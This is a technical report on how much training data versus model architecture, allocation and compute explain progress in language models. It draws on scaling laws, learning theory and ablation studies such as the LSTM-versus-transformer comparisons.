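# Training data and model architecture: what each contributes to machine learning capability

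## Data, architecture, compute and capability: the terms and the measurement problem

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers little by little until the output fits the examples. What the network can do afterwards depends on the examples (data), the form of the network (architecture), and the amount of arithmetic performed (compute). All three have improved or grown together since about 2010, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress each one explains.

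The answer matters for forecasts because good new text may run out before good new designs do, or the reverse. It also matters for regulation because several laws identify risky models by their size or training compute, and a change in training data can improve a model without increasing either.

### A language model taken apart

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published the training text and code along with the finished weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built the models. Like other language models, they predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

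Olmo 3's architecture is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text first draws on earlier positions, an operation called attention, and is then processed separately. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Before training, these are random numbers, but the architecture is already complete. The model recipe is the architecture plus the training choices other than the data: the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text; the parameters' starting values; and the schedule that changes the size of the adjustments during training.

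Training data means all the data used to update a model's weights. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources and academic PDFs. It then trained the model on 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code and question answering, and another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. Post-training used worked answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever succeeded.

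After training, the weights stay fixed. A user who pastes a contract into the prompt gives the model deployment-time data, which informs the answer but doesn't change the weights. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses "data" for both training data and deployment-time data. The distinction matters because a regulator can inspect a training corpus before release, but not the prompts users will write later.

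A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions that the model gets right. Olmo 3.1 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, scores 86.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Ai2's earlier model of the same size, OLMo 2 Instruct, scored 77.1 and 0.9. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the test, with a gain of 9.3 points on MMLU and 77.2 on the AIME. We can't tell from these scores what caused the improvement, because Ai2 replaced the data at every stage and also changed its training methods between the two models.

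### Loss, the scaling law and the cost of training

Small models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so developers also track the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With a probability of one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39.

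Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text at the company DeepMind, and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is known as a scaling law:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because human text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and found that the original constants were inaccurate, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program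 had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

The term B/D^β describes only the effect of training on more of the same text, not everything that data contributes. The formula has no variables for the network's design or the text's content, so the constants absorb the effects of both. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the models behind the fit were all transformers of one type, trained on a single pass through one corpus with one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The constants must be fitted again for another design or corpus. Even with the same design and corpus, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates from low-compute training runs to high-compute ones.

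Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains the 6. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six. For the pretraining of Olmo 3, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula omits some of the operations that attention requires in long texts, and this figure excludes post-training, which took roughly 9 of the project's 56 days.

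### Amount, content and allocation

"More data" or "better data" can refer to the amount of text or to its content. The amount, D, is ambiguous because a model may train on the same document several times. For example, Ai2 deliberately repeated some high-quality documents, so the 5.5 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on include duplicates. Two corpora of equal length can have completely different content.

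Allocation is the division of a fixed compute budget between model size and amount of data. Under C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must be trained on less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the scaling law leaves the loss dependent on N alone. If N is too small, the penalty for limited model size dominates, and if N is too large, the penalty for limited data does. The N that minimizes loss grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) stresses in its derivation that α and β are nearly equal. The exponent is therefore close to one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes little as the budget grows. With the corrected constants, that ratio is about 20.

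Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a large range of tasks. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and nearly three quarters of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from too little training data.

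DeepMind's progress came from better allocation, rather than from better text or a new kind of network. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts this as an algorithmic advance, which is defensible but can easily mislead a reader who takes "algorithmic" to mean "architectural". From here on, this report treats allocation as separate from both data and architecture.

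The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model with far more training, because each answer then costs less to produce. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality text favored fewer tokens per parameter.

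### Why loss needs a common test set

Suppose one laboratory trains a model on tax forms, another trains one on novels, and each measures loss on held-back pages from its own corpus. Tax forms repeat themselves, so the tax-form model will probably have a lower E in the scaling law and a lower loss, but this wouldn't show that it is more capable. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) used ten benchmarks to compare models trained on corpora from different years in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, and used loss only for choices within a single corpus.

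Testing every model on the same text solves part of the problem. Ai2 has a test set of 18,523 documents from sources including web crawls, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) reuses it. But a shared test set will favor whichever training corpus resembles it most. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested their models on unfamiliar kinds of text, the loss fell in step with the loss on familiar text but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. That gap would differ between models trained on different corpora, so comparing their losses partly measures how closely each corpus resembles the test set.

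Loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers, because one with a larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens, each harder to guess. The usual remedy is bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this measure also favors some vocabulary sizes. On English web text, networks that have learned nothing and spread their guesses evenly over the vocabulary get their best bits per byte with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens.

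Schaeffer and Koyejo then compared models trained with 85 tokenizer variants on the same documents in the same order. Bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on a mathematics benchmark, and even less on three other benchmarks. One of their examples, a multiple-choice question about which equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system, shows why. Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts the whole string "breathing mask", while accuracy depends only on whether the model scores that string above "safety goggles" and the other options. Because this evidence comes from changing the tokenizer, it doesn't show that loss is a poor guide when the tokenizer and corpus stay fixed.

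### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one benchmark may represent a much larger improvement than ten points on another, so researchers like to express improvements in terms of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the estimated compute needed to reach the same score without it.

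Suppose the old method scores 50 with 10^22 FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A cleaner corpus raises the score at 10^22 FLOP to 60. The old method would need 10^23 FLOP to score 60, so the cleaner corpus gives a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

This need not be a fixed property of the cleaner corpus. Suppose models trained on it gain 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, while models trained on the old corpus gain 10. The new method then needs about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP to match the old score of 50, which reduces compute by a factor of only 3.2. At 10^21 FLOP both methods score 40, so there is no gain. The gain from improvements of this kind depends on scale, and an experiment on small models can miss most of it.

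Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that people often conflate the two directions of comparison, and that in image recognition the choice of performance level alone can change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of ten. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help on nearly everything, while many improvements help in only one domain.

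### Why a share of progress may have no unique value

Even with perfect measurements, "what share of the progress came from data?" may lack a single answer. Take these invented benchmark scores:

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 45 |
| New data | 52 | 65 |

The total improvement is 25 points. If the data changes first, it adds 12 points (40 to 52) and the design adds the remaining 13. If the design changes first, it adds 5 points (40 to 45) and the data adds the remaining 20. Data's share is therefore 48 percent or 80 percent, depending on the order, and both calculations are correct. The shares differ because the separate gains of 12 and 5 points total only 17, and the other 8 points appear only when the new data and the new design are used together.

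The standard solution is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors can be added. Data gets (12 + 20)/2 = 16 points and design gets (5 + 13)/2 = 9, so the rule splits the 8 joint points equally. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but no experiment could show that half of the joint points belong to data. The Shapley value can also be the wrong number for a practical question. For a laboratory that must keep the old design, the new data would add 12 points, not 16.

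Several studies of AI progress report Shapley shares, but none of them gives the content of the data a share of its own. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), divide the credit among algorithms, compute and the amount of data. Ho and colleagues separate the growth of models and datasets from gains in efficiency, and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better data from better use of data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the credit among scale, progress common to the whole industry, and the advantages of particular companies.

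A more basic difficulty is that the historical record seldom covers the whole table. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 supply only the top left and bottom right corners. Someone has to train the two mixed models before Shapley's rule, or any other, can split the credit.

### Items that fit neither side

Anson Ho has used the phrase "algorithmic progress" himself, but he writes in a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI that it is probably a misnomer, because estimates of it include gains from better data. Some items would be hard to classify under any name.

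This report counts the tokenizer as part of the model recipe, although developers usually derive its vocabulary from a body of text and then use it to split all later text into tokens for the model. Patel and Han gave every model the same tokenizer, so their results attribute tokenizer improvements to neither data nor the model recipe.

Synthetic data is text that another model wrote, and distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Both change the weights, so both count as training data. But some of the resulting capability comes from the earlier model, which had its own architecture and training compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That thirtyfold saving excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Where distillation matters to a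 result, the teacher's compute should be reported with it.

Reinforcement learning tasks are the most contested case. A developer supplies problems and a way to grade the answers, and the model learns from its own graded attempts. In this report, training data includes the problems, the grading and the attempts, and the model recipe includes the rule that turns rewards into weight changes.

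## What theory says data and architecture can each supply

The no-free-lunch theorems show that data alone are not enough for a learner that has no preference among the patterns that fit the data. The universal approximation theorems show that networks of many different designs can represent almost any function. Neither result establishes how much design matters, although people sometimes cite the first to show that it is decisive and the second to show that it hardly matters.

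### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner tries six kinds and must guess whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possible cases. Whatever the learner guesses, both guesses are right in one case, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the fourth. If the four cases are equally likely, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on the untried kinds, even one that always guesses against the pattern so far.

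Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a general version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels, and draw the true labeling uniformly at random from all functions from X to Y. For any algorithm and any training set that omits some inputs, the expected error rate on the omitted inputs is

(|Y| − 1)/|Y|

which is the error rate of random guessing. The theorem counts only unseen inputs because otherwise, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, an algorithm could earn credit for reproducing its training set.

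The result depends on the uniform draw, which makes the seen labels uninformative about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter note that, under the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one after a thousand years of blue skies. Even without this assumption, no algorithm that takes only data as input succeeds in every situation, so every such algorithm needs an inductive bias.

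The theorem does not determine how specialized that bias must be. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a general preference for simple patterns provides much of the bias needed. Almost all possible datasets look like noise, because at most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far better than that. The researchers also turned tables about ad clicks and airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks provably generalized well, although the tables had no spatial structure. One architecture can therefore serve many domains, which is roughly what has happened with transformers.

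An algorithm with a good inductive bias can still fail if its training data is badly chosen. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings, and the correct label is the first digit. If an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data is trained only on the eight strings that begin with 0, it will probably predict 0 for every string and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it is trained on, it will very likely find the right rule.

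### Universal approximation

The classical theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose activation function (the nonlinear operation that each unit applies) is not a polynomial. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, some such network stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region.

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves a counterpart for transformers. For any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors on such a region, some transformer comes within ε on average over the region. Its layers can have just two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, provided that training can adjust the numbers that mark each token's position. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) lists similar theorems for other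 designs, including convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

However, the construction in Yun and colleagues' proof needs a very large number of layers. It divides the inputs into a grid with spacing δ, uses attention to give each token in each context its own code, and then looks up the right output for each code. The attention part alone needs δ^(−d) + 1 layers, where d is the number of values that represent each token. With a spacing of 0.1 and only ten values per token, that is about ten billion layers.

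The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish whether training would find them or how many examples that would take. Two universal architectures can differ enormously in the size and the data they need for the same task, so the choice between them still matters.

### Exponents from the geometry of the data

The extra data or parameters a developer needs for a given improvement depend on the exponents α and β in the scaling law. Several theories derive these exponents from properties of the data.

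Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but real photographs fill very little of that space, and a network may need only a few independent features to tell them apart. The surface on which the data lie is the data manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, d. Suppose a network with N parameters cuts the manifold into about N cells of width s, so that N = s^(−d). If the network fits a linear piece in each cell and the true function is smooth, the error in a cell is proportional to s². The avoidable loss is proportional to the square of that error, s⁴, which gives

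L − E ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d

Halving the avoidable loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters: 4 times as many when d = 8 and 32 times when d = 20.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to data. With D random examples, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the functions involved have bounded slopes, the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), and if they are smoother, the expected exponent is again about 4/d. The argument assumes that the network fits every training example exactly, which a language model trained in a single pass doesn't do. It also applies only to the resource that is the bottleneck. If data are the bottleneck and a developer widens the network instead, the loss approaches a plateau with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or design. *Scaling and renormalization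 in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the bottleneck resource and the other resource show their different exponents at the same time, so these are not separate regimes.

In this theory, the data largely set the exponent, and architecture affects it only by changing d. A better architecture would usually lower the loss by the same factor at every size. Researchers can test this prediction by measuring exponents, and Bahri and colleagues found some support for it in image classifiers. Switching datasets or adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent, while merging the labels into broader classes did not.

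Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with a known number of input features, and 4/α closely matched the measured dimension. The match was much worse for language models, whose exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while measurements inside the networks gave at least 90. The theory permits this gap because the loss can fall faster than the formula predicts when the true function is unusually simple, but in that case the theory no longer predicts the exponent.

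The corrected Chinchilla constants widen the mismatch, since α = 0.348 implies a dimension of only 11 or 12. Part of the difference between the two exponents arises because the formula that gave 0.076 had no term E for irreducible loss. An inferred dimension can therefore depend as much on the choice of formula as on language. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers a dimension of at least 7.4 for molecular data from a data exponent of 0.54. As Sharma and Kaplan note, the theory would be tautological without an independent measurement of d, so inferring d from the exponent applies the theory but does not test it.

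### Exponents from the frequency of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the smooth surface with indivisible pieces of knowledge called quanta, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of predictions that use the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum is used about 630 times less often than the first. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that depend on it. After a network has learned n quanta, its avoidable loss is proportional to the share of predictions that depend on the quanta it hasn't learned, and so to n^(−α).

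If each quantum takes up c parameters, then n = N/c and the exponent for model size is α. For data, suppose the network needs τ examples that use a quantum in order to learn it. The rarest quantum that reaches this threshold has n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so

β = α/(α+1)

Neither c nor τ affects the exponents. At every scale, halving the number of parameters an architecture needs to store each skill helps as much as doubling the model's size.

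The researchers built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with these frequencies. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. On real language, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than dropping suddenly at one, in tests of the Pythia models, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. If quanta exist in language, most predictions must depend on many of them.

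The formula also makes β smaller than α, which the Chinchilla fit contradicts. For α = 0.348, it predicts β = 0.258, but the corrected fit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps, which should equal the data exponent in single-pass training. The manifold theory matches the relationship between α and β better because it makes them equal, but it predicts their size poorly.

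*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations of these exponents, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to language models. It is plausible that data determines the exponent and architecture determines the constant, but nobody has yet derived a language model's exponent from measurements of its training text.

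### Choosing the data to beat the power law

Both theories assume that a developer takes examples as they come. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analyzed what happens when the developer selects them. Their mathematical model is a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and here learns from examples labeled by another perceptron. Let r be the number of training examples per parameter. With random examples the test error ε falls slowly, because most new examples repeat what earlier ones already revealed. With the best selection it falls at least exponentially:

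random examples: ε ∝ 1/r
best selection: ε falls at least as fast as e^(−kr), for some constant k > 0

With a large pool of examples, the best selection keeps the hardest ones, meaning those closest to the decision boundary, and it keeps a smaller fraction of the pool as the pool grows. If the fraction stays fixed, the error returns to the power law. Keeping the hardest examples does harm when the pool is small, and keeping the easy ones works better.

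The result assumes random Gaussian inputs, a very large number of dimensions, and a perfect ranking of examples by difficulty. If the classifier that does the ranking is off by an angle of 10 degrees, pruning a large pool below 24 percent of its original size brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. The exponential relationship also applies only to the number of examples used in training. The developer still has to gather and rank an ever larger pool.

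Sorscher and colleagues saw errors fall faster than a power law in image classifiers on three datasets. On the largest, ImageNet, most methods of ranking images did poorly, and the best let them discard about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by a score generally fail when they keep 30 percent or less of the data, which is where the large gains should appear. So a given architecture can beat the power law, but doing so by a wide margin takes a much better ranking than these methods provided.

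### Limits that no training data can lift

Some limits follow from the architecture alone. Recurrent networks and state space models, such as Mamba, read a text one token at a time and store whatever they will need later in a fixed-size state. A transformer can look back at every token in its input, so its memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on copying.

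Suppose the state holds b bits and the model must repeat n tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. There are V^n possible strings but only 2^b possible states. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can reproduce at most one string per state. Its chance of success is at most 2^b/V^n, and reliable copying requires

b ≥ n·log₂ V

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens need about 15,600 bits. A model with 15,000 bits would succeed with probability at most about 2^(−610). More training data can't help, because training changes the weights and the bound holds for all weights.

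A two-layer transformer can do the task. At each step it finds the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputs the token that came next. This works unless the same short sequence appears twice.

The bound is less restrictive in practice than it may seem. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 random tokens, and more of ordinary text, which is compressible. But a model with a large enough state may still not learn to use it. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. They also tested Pythia transformers and fixed-state Mamba models trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at looking up a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries.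 The Mamba models had slightly lower loss, so comparing losses would not have revealed this weakness.

The order of the input can matter as much as its length. When the item to look up came before the list, fixed-state models handled lists much longer than any in their training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. Users can therefore sometimes rearrange a prompt to avoid a limit that no training corpus could remove.

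Transformers have a different weakness, which comes from their fixed number of layers. Jelassi and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith that an idealized type of transformer can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can. These circuits are networks of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. The gates work in successive rounds, and the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input. One problem that may be too hard for such circuits is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of swaps. A person can follow the swaps one by one, but a transformer that must answer immediately has the same number of rounds for ten swaps as for ten thousand. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no constant-depth threshold circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem for lists of every length. This doesn't conflict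 with universal approximation, which fixes the length of the input and lets the number of layers grow.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it can read that order back and apply just the next swap. For ten thousand swaps, it makes ten thousand successive passes through the layers. The answer takes longer to produce, and the model must first have learned to write useful steps, which depends on its training data. Good data can therefore make up for the limited depth of a single pass, but only if the model is allowed to write enough steps.

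### Symmetry: build it in or learn it from data

Sometimes either the architecture or the data can supply the same knowledge. For example, rotating a scene of colliding blocks rotates the correct prediction with it. A network f is equivariant to a transformation g, such as a rotation, if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x. A developer can design the network so that this equation always holds, or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples, a method called data augmentation.

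*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between rigid objects, using training budgets between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP. When training examples were scarce, the equivariant model did much better than the ordinary one trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary model went through the data thousands of times.

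It didn't close the gap in compute. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model had about half the ordinary model's loss for the same number of operations. At 10^18 FLOP, the fitted curves imply a compute-equivalent gain of about 12. But the operation count is idealized. Real training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant model ran less efficiently on the hardware, so much of the gain could disappear in practice. The fitted curves would also meet at around 10^27 FLOP, though the uncertainty is large enough that they may never meet. The experiments covered only one task and a thousandfold range of compute, which is too little to establish whether the advantage lasts.

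Some prominent developers have chosen to rely on data. Brehmer and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses a non-equivariant architecture with augmentation. But augmentation isn't always enough. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks that outline objects in images when individual objects changed size but the background didn't. Training on resized objects made the outlines more consistent but didn't guarantee consistency, and neither did an extra penalty for inconsistent outlines during training.

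## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data fixed

To isolate what an architecture contributes, researchers train two networks on the same text and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for some of the main innovations in language models between 2012 and 2023. In the 2026 revision of their paper, nearly all of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct comes from two changes, only one of which is architectural. That conclusion relies on a long extrapolation from very small models.

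### Small changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer of just 3.6 million parameters on C4, a corpus of web text. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the variants could reach.

The gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers passing through the network (normalization) before each operation instead of after it. A newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent. Replacing the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW, a newer optimizer, gave 1.67×, but that isn't an architectural change.

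If these gains were independent, multiplying them would give the total. The researchers tested this with a "Retro" transformer, which combined the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7× improvement, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

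This shortfall can occur even if the innovations aren't redundant. Suppose two components each give 1.1× alone and 2× together. Removing either one from the finished network then reduces the gain by a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying the two reductions gives 3.3× rather than 2×, because each ablation counts the extra gain from combining them in full. Gundlach and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that an old part does worse in a modern network than in its original one.

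The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. The refinements to the transformer may therefore interact much less than the fitted curves suggest.

### LSTM against transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a type of recurrent network. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They estimated the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

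transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

In the comparison used for the ablations, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needs 29 times as much. At the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, the transformer's gain is about 77×. Earlier estimates were lower. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60× gain to the transition, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP.

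The gain grows with scale because the exponents differ. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute, C, raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

It also conflicts with the simplest version of the theory that data sets the exponent and architecture sets only the constant. That version works fairly well within the transformer family, since the Retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, but it fails for the LSTM. Other evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little change in exponents across architectures, and a speech study in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

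### Extrapolation to 2023

Notable models in 2023 used around 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Extending the fitted curves to that budget gives the following reconstruction, in which the shares use logarithms because the gains multiply:

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |
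| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88 percent that the paper attributes to scale-dependent innovations. Rebalancing changes allocation, so architecture accounts for 72 percent plus part of the last row. The 2.6× includes an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which the team didn't test. Ho and colleagues' estimate from the historical record, 22,000×, is 6.5 times as large as the total here, and better data may explain some of the difference.

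The 3.7× gain comes from a calculation, not an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers first divided their compute as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, then switched to the Chinchilla ratio. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's formula, which at the 2023 budget gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens. The calculation also uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, the gain is about 2.4×.

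The 352× figure is much less secure. The largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the curves extend almost five powers of ten beyond the data. The largest LSTM took about 10^17, so even the 29× figure seems to need a short extrapolation. Epoch AI objected to the first version of the paper on these grounds, and added that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale, so two lines that diverge among small models could run parallel or converge among large ones.

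Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the gap between the two exponents by changing the gap by 25 percent in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, a change of a factor of seven or more in either direction, so it is a rough estimate. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

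The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. The team used a single layer because it beat two layers at every size they tested, but nobody knows whether that would hold for a model a thousand times larger. The training signal reached back just 32 tokens in the LSTM, which may have hurt its performance. They also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage on longer texts. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

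*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave an estimate of 6,930× in its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference and 3,360× for the same period in the later revision. The share has been steadier. MIT FutureTech, which produced the study, reported 91 percent in its summary of the first version, though for the larger budgets of 2025. I therefore would not treat 352× as a measurement, but a widening gap between LSTMs and transformers is well supported within the range that the team tested.

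### The choice of reference model

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that share one design and get more compute every year. The transformers' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

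Both figures are correct. The first is relevant to how much worse off the field would be without the transformer, while the second is more useful to a developer who already has one and wants to know what newer designs add.

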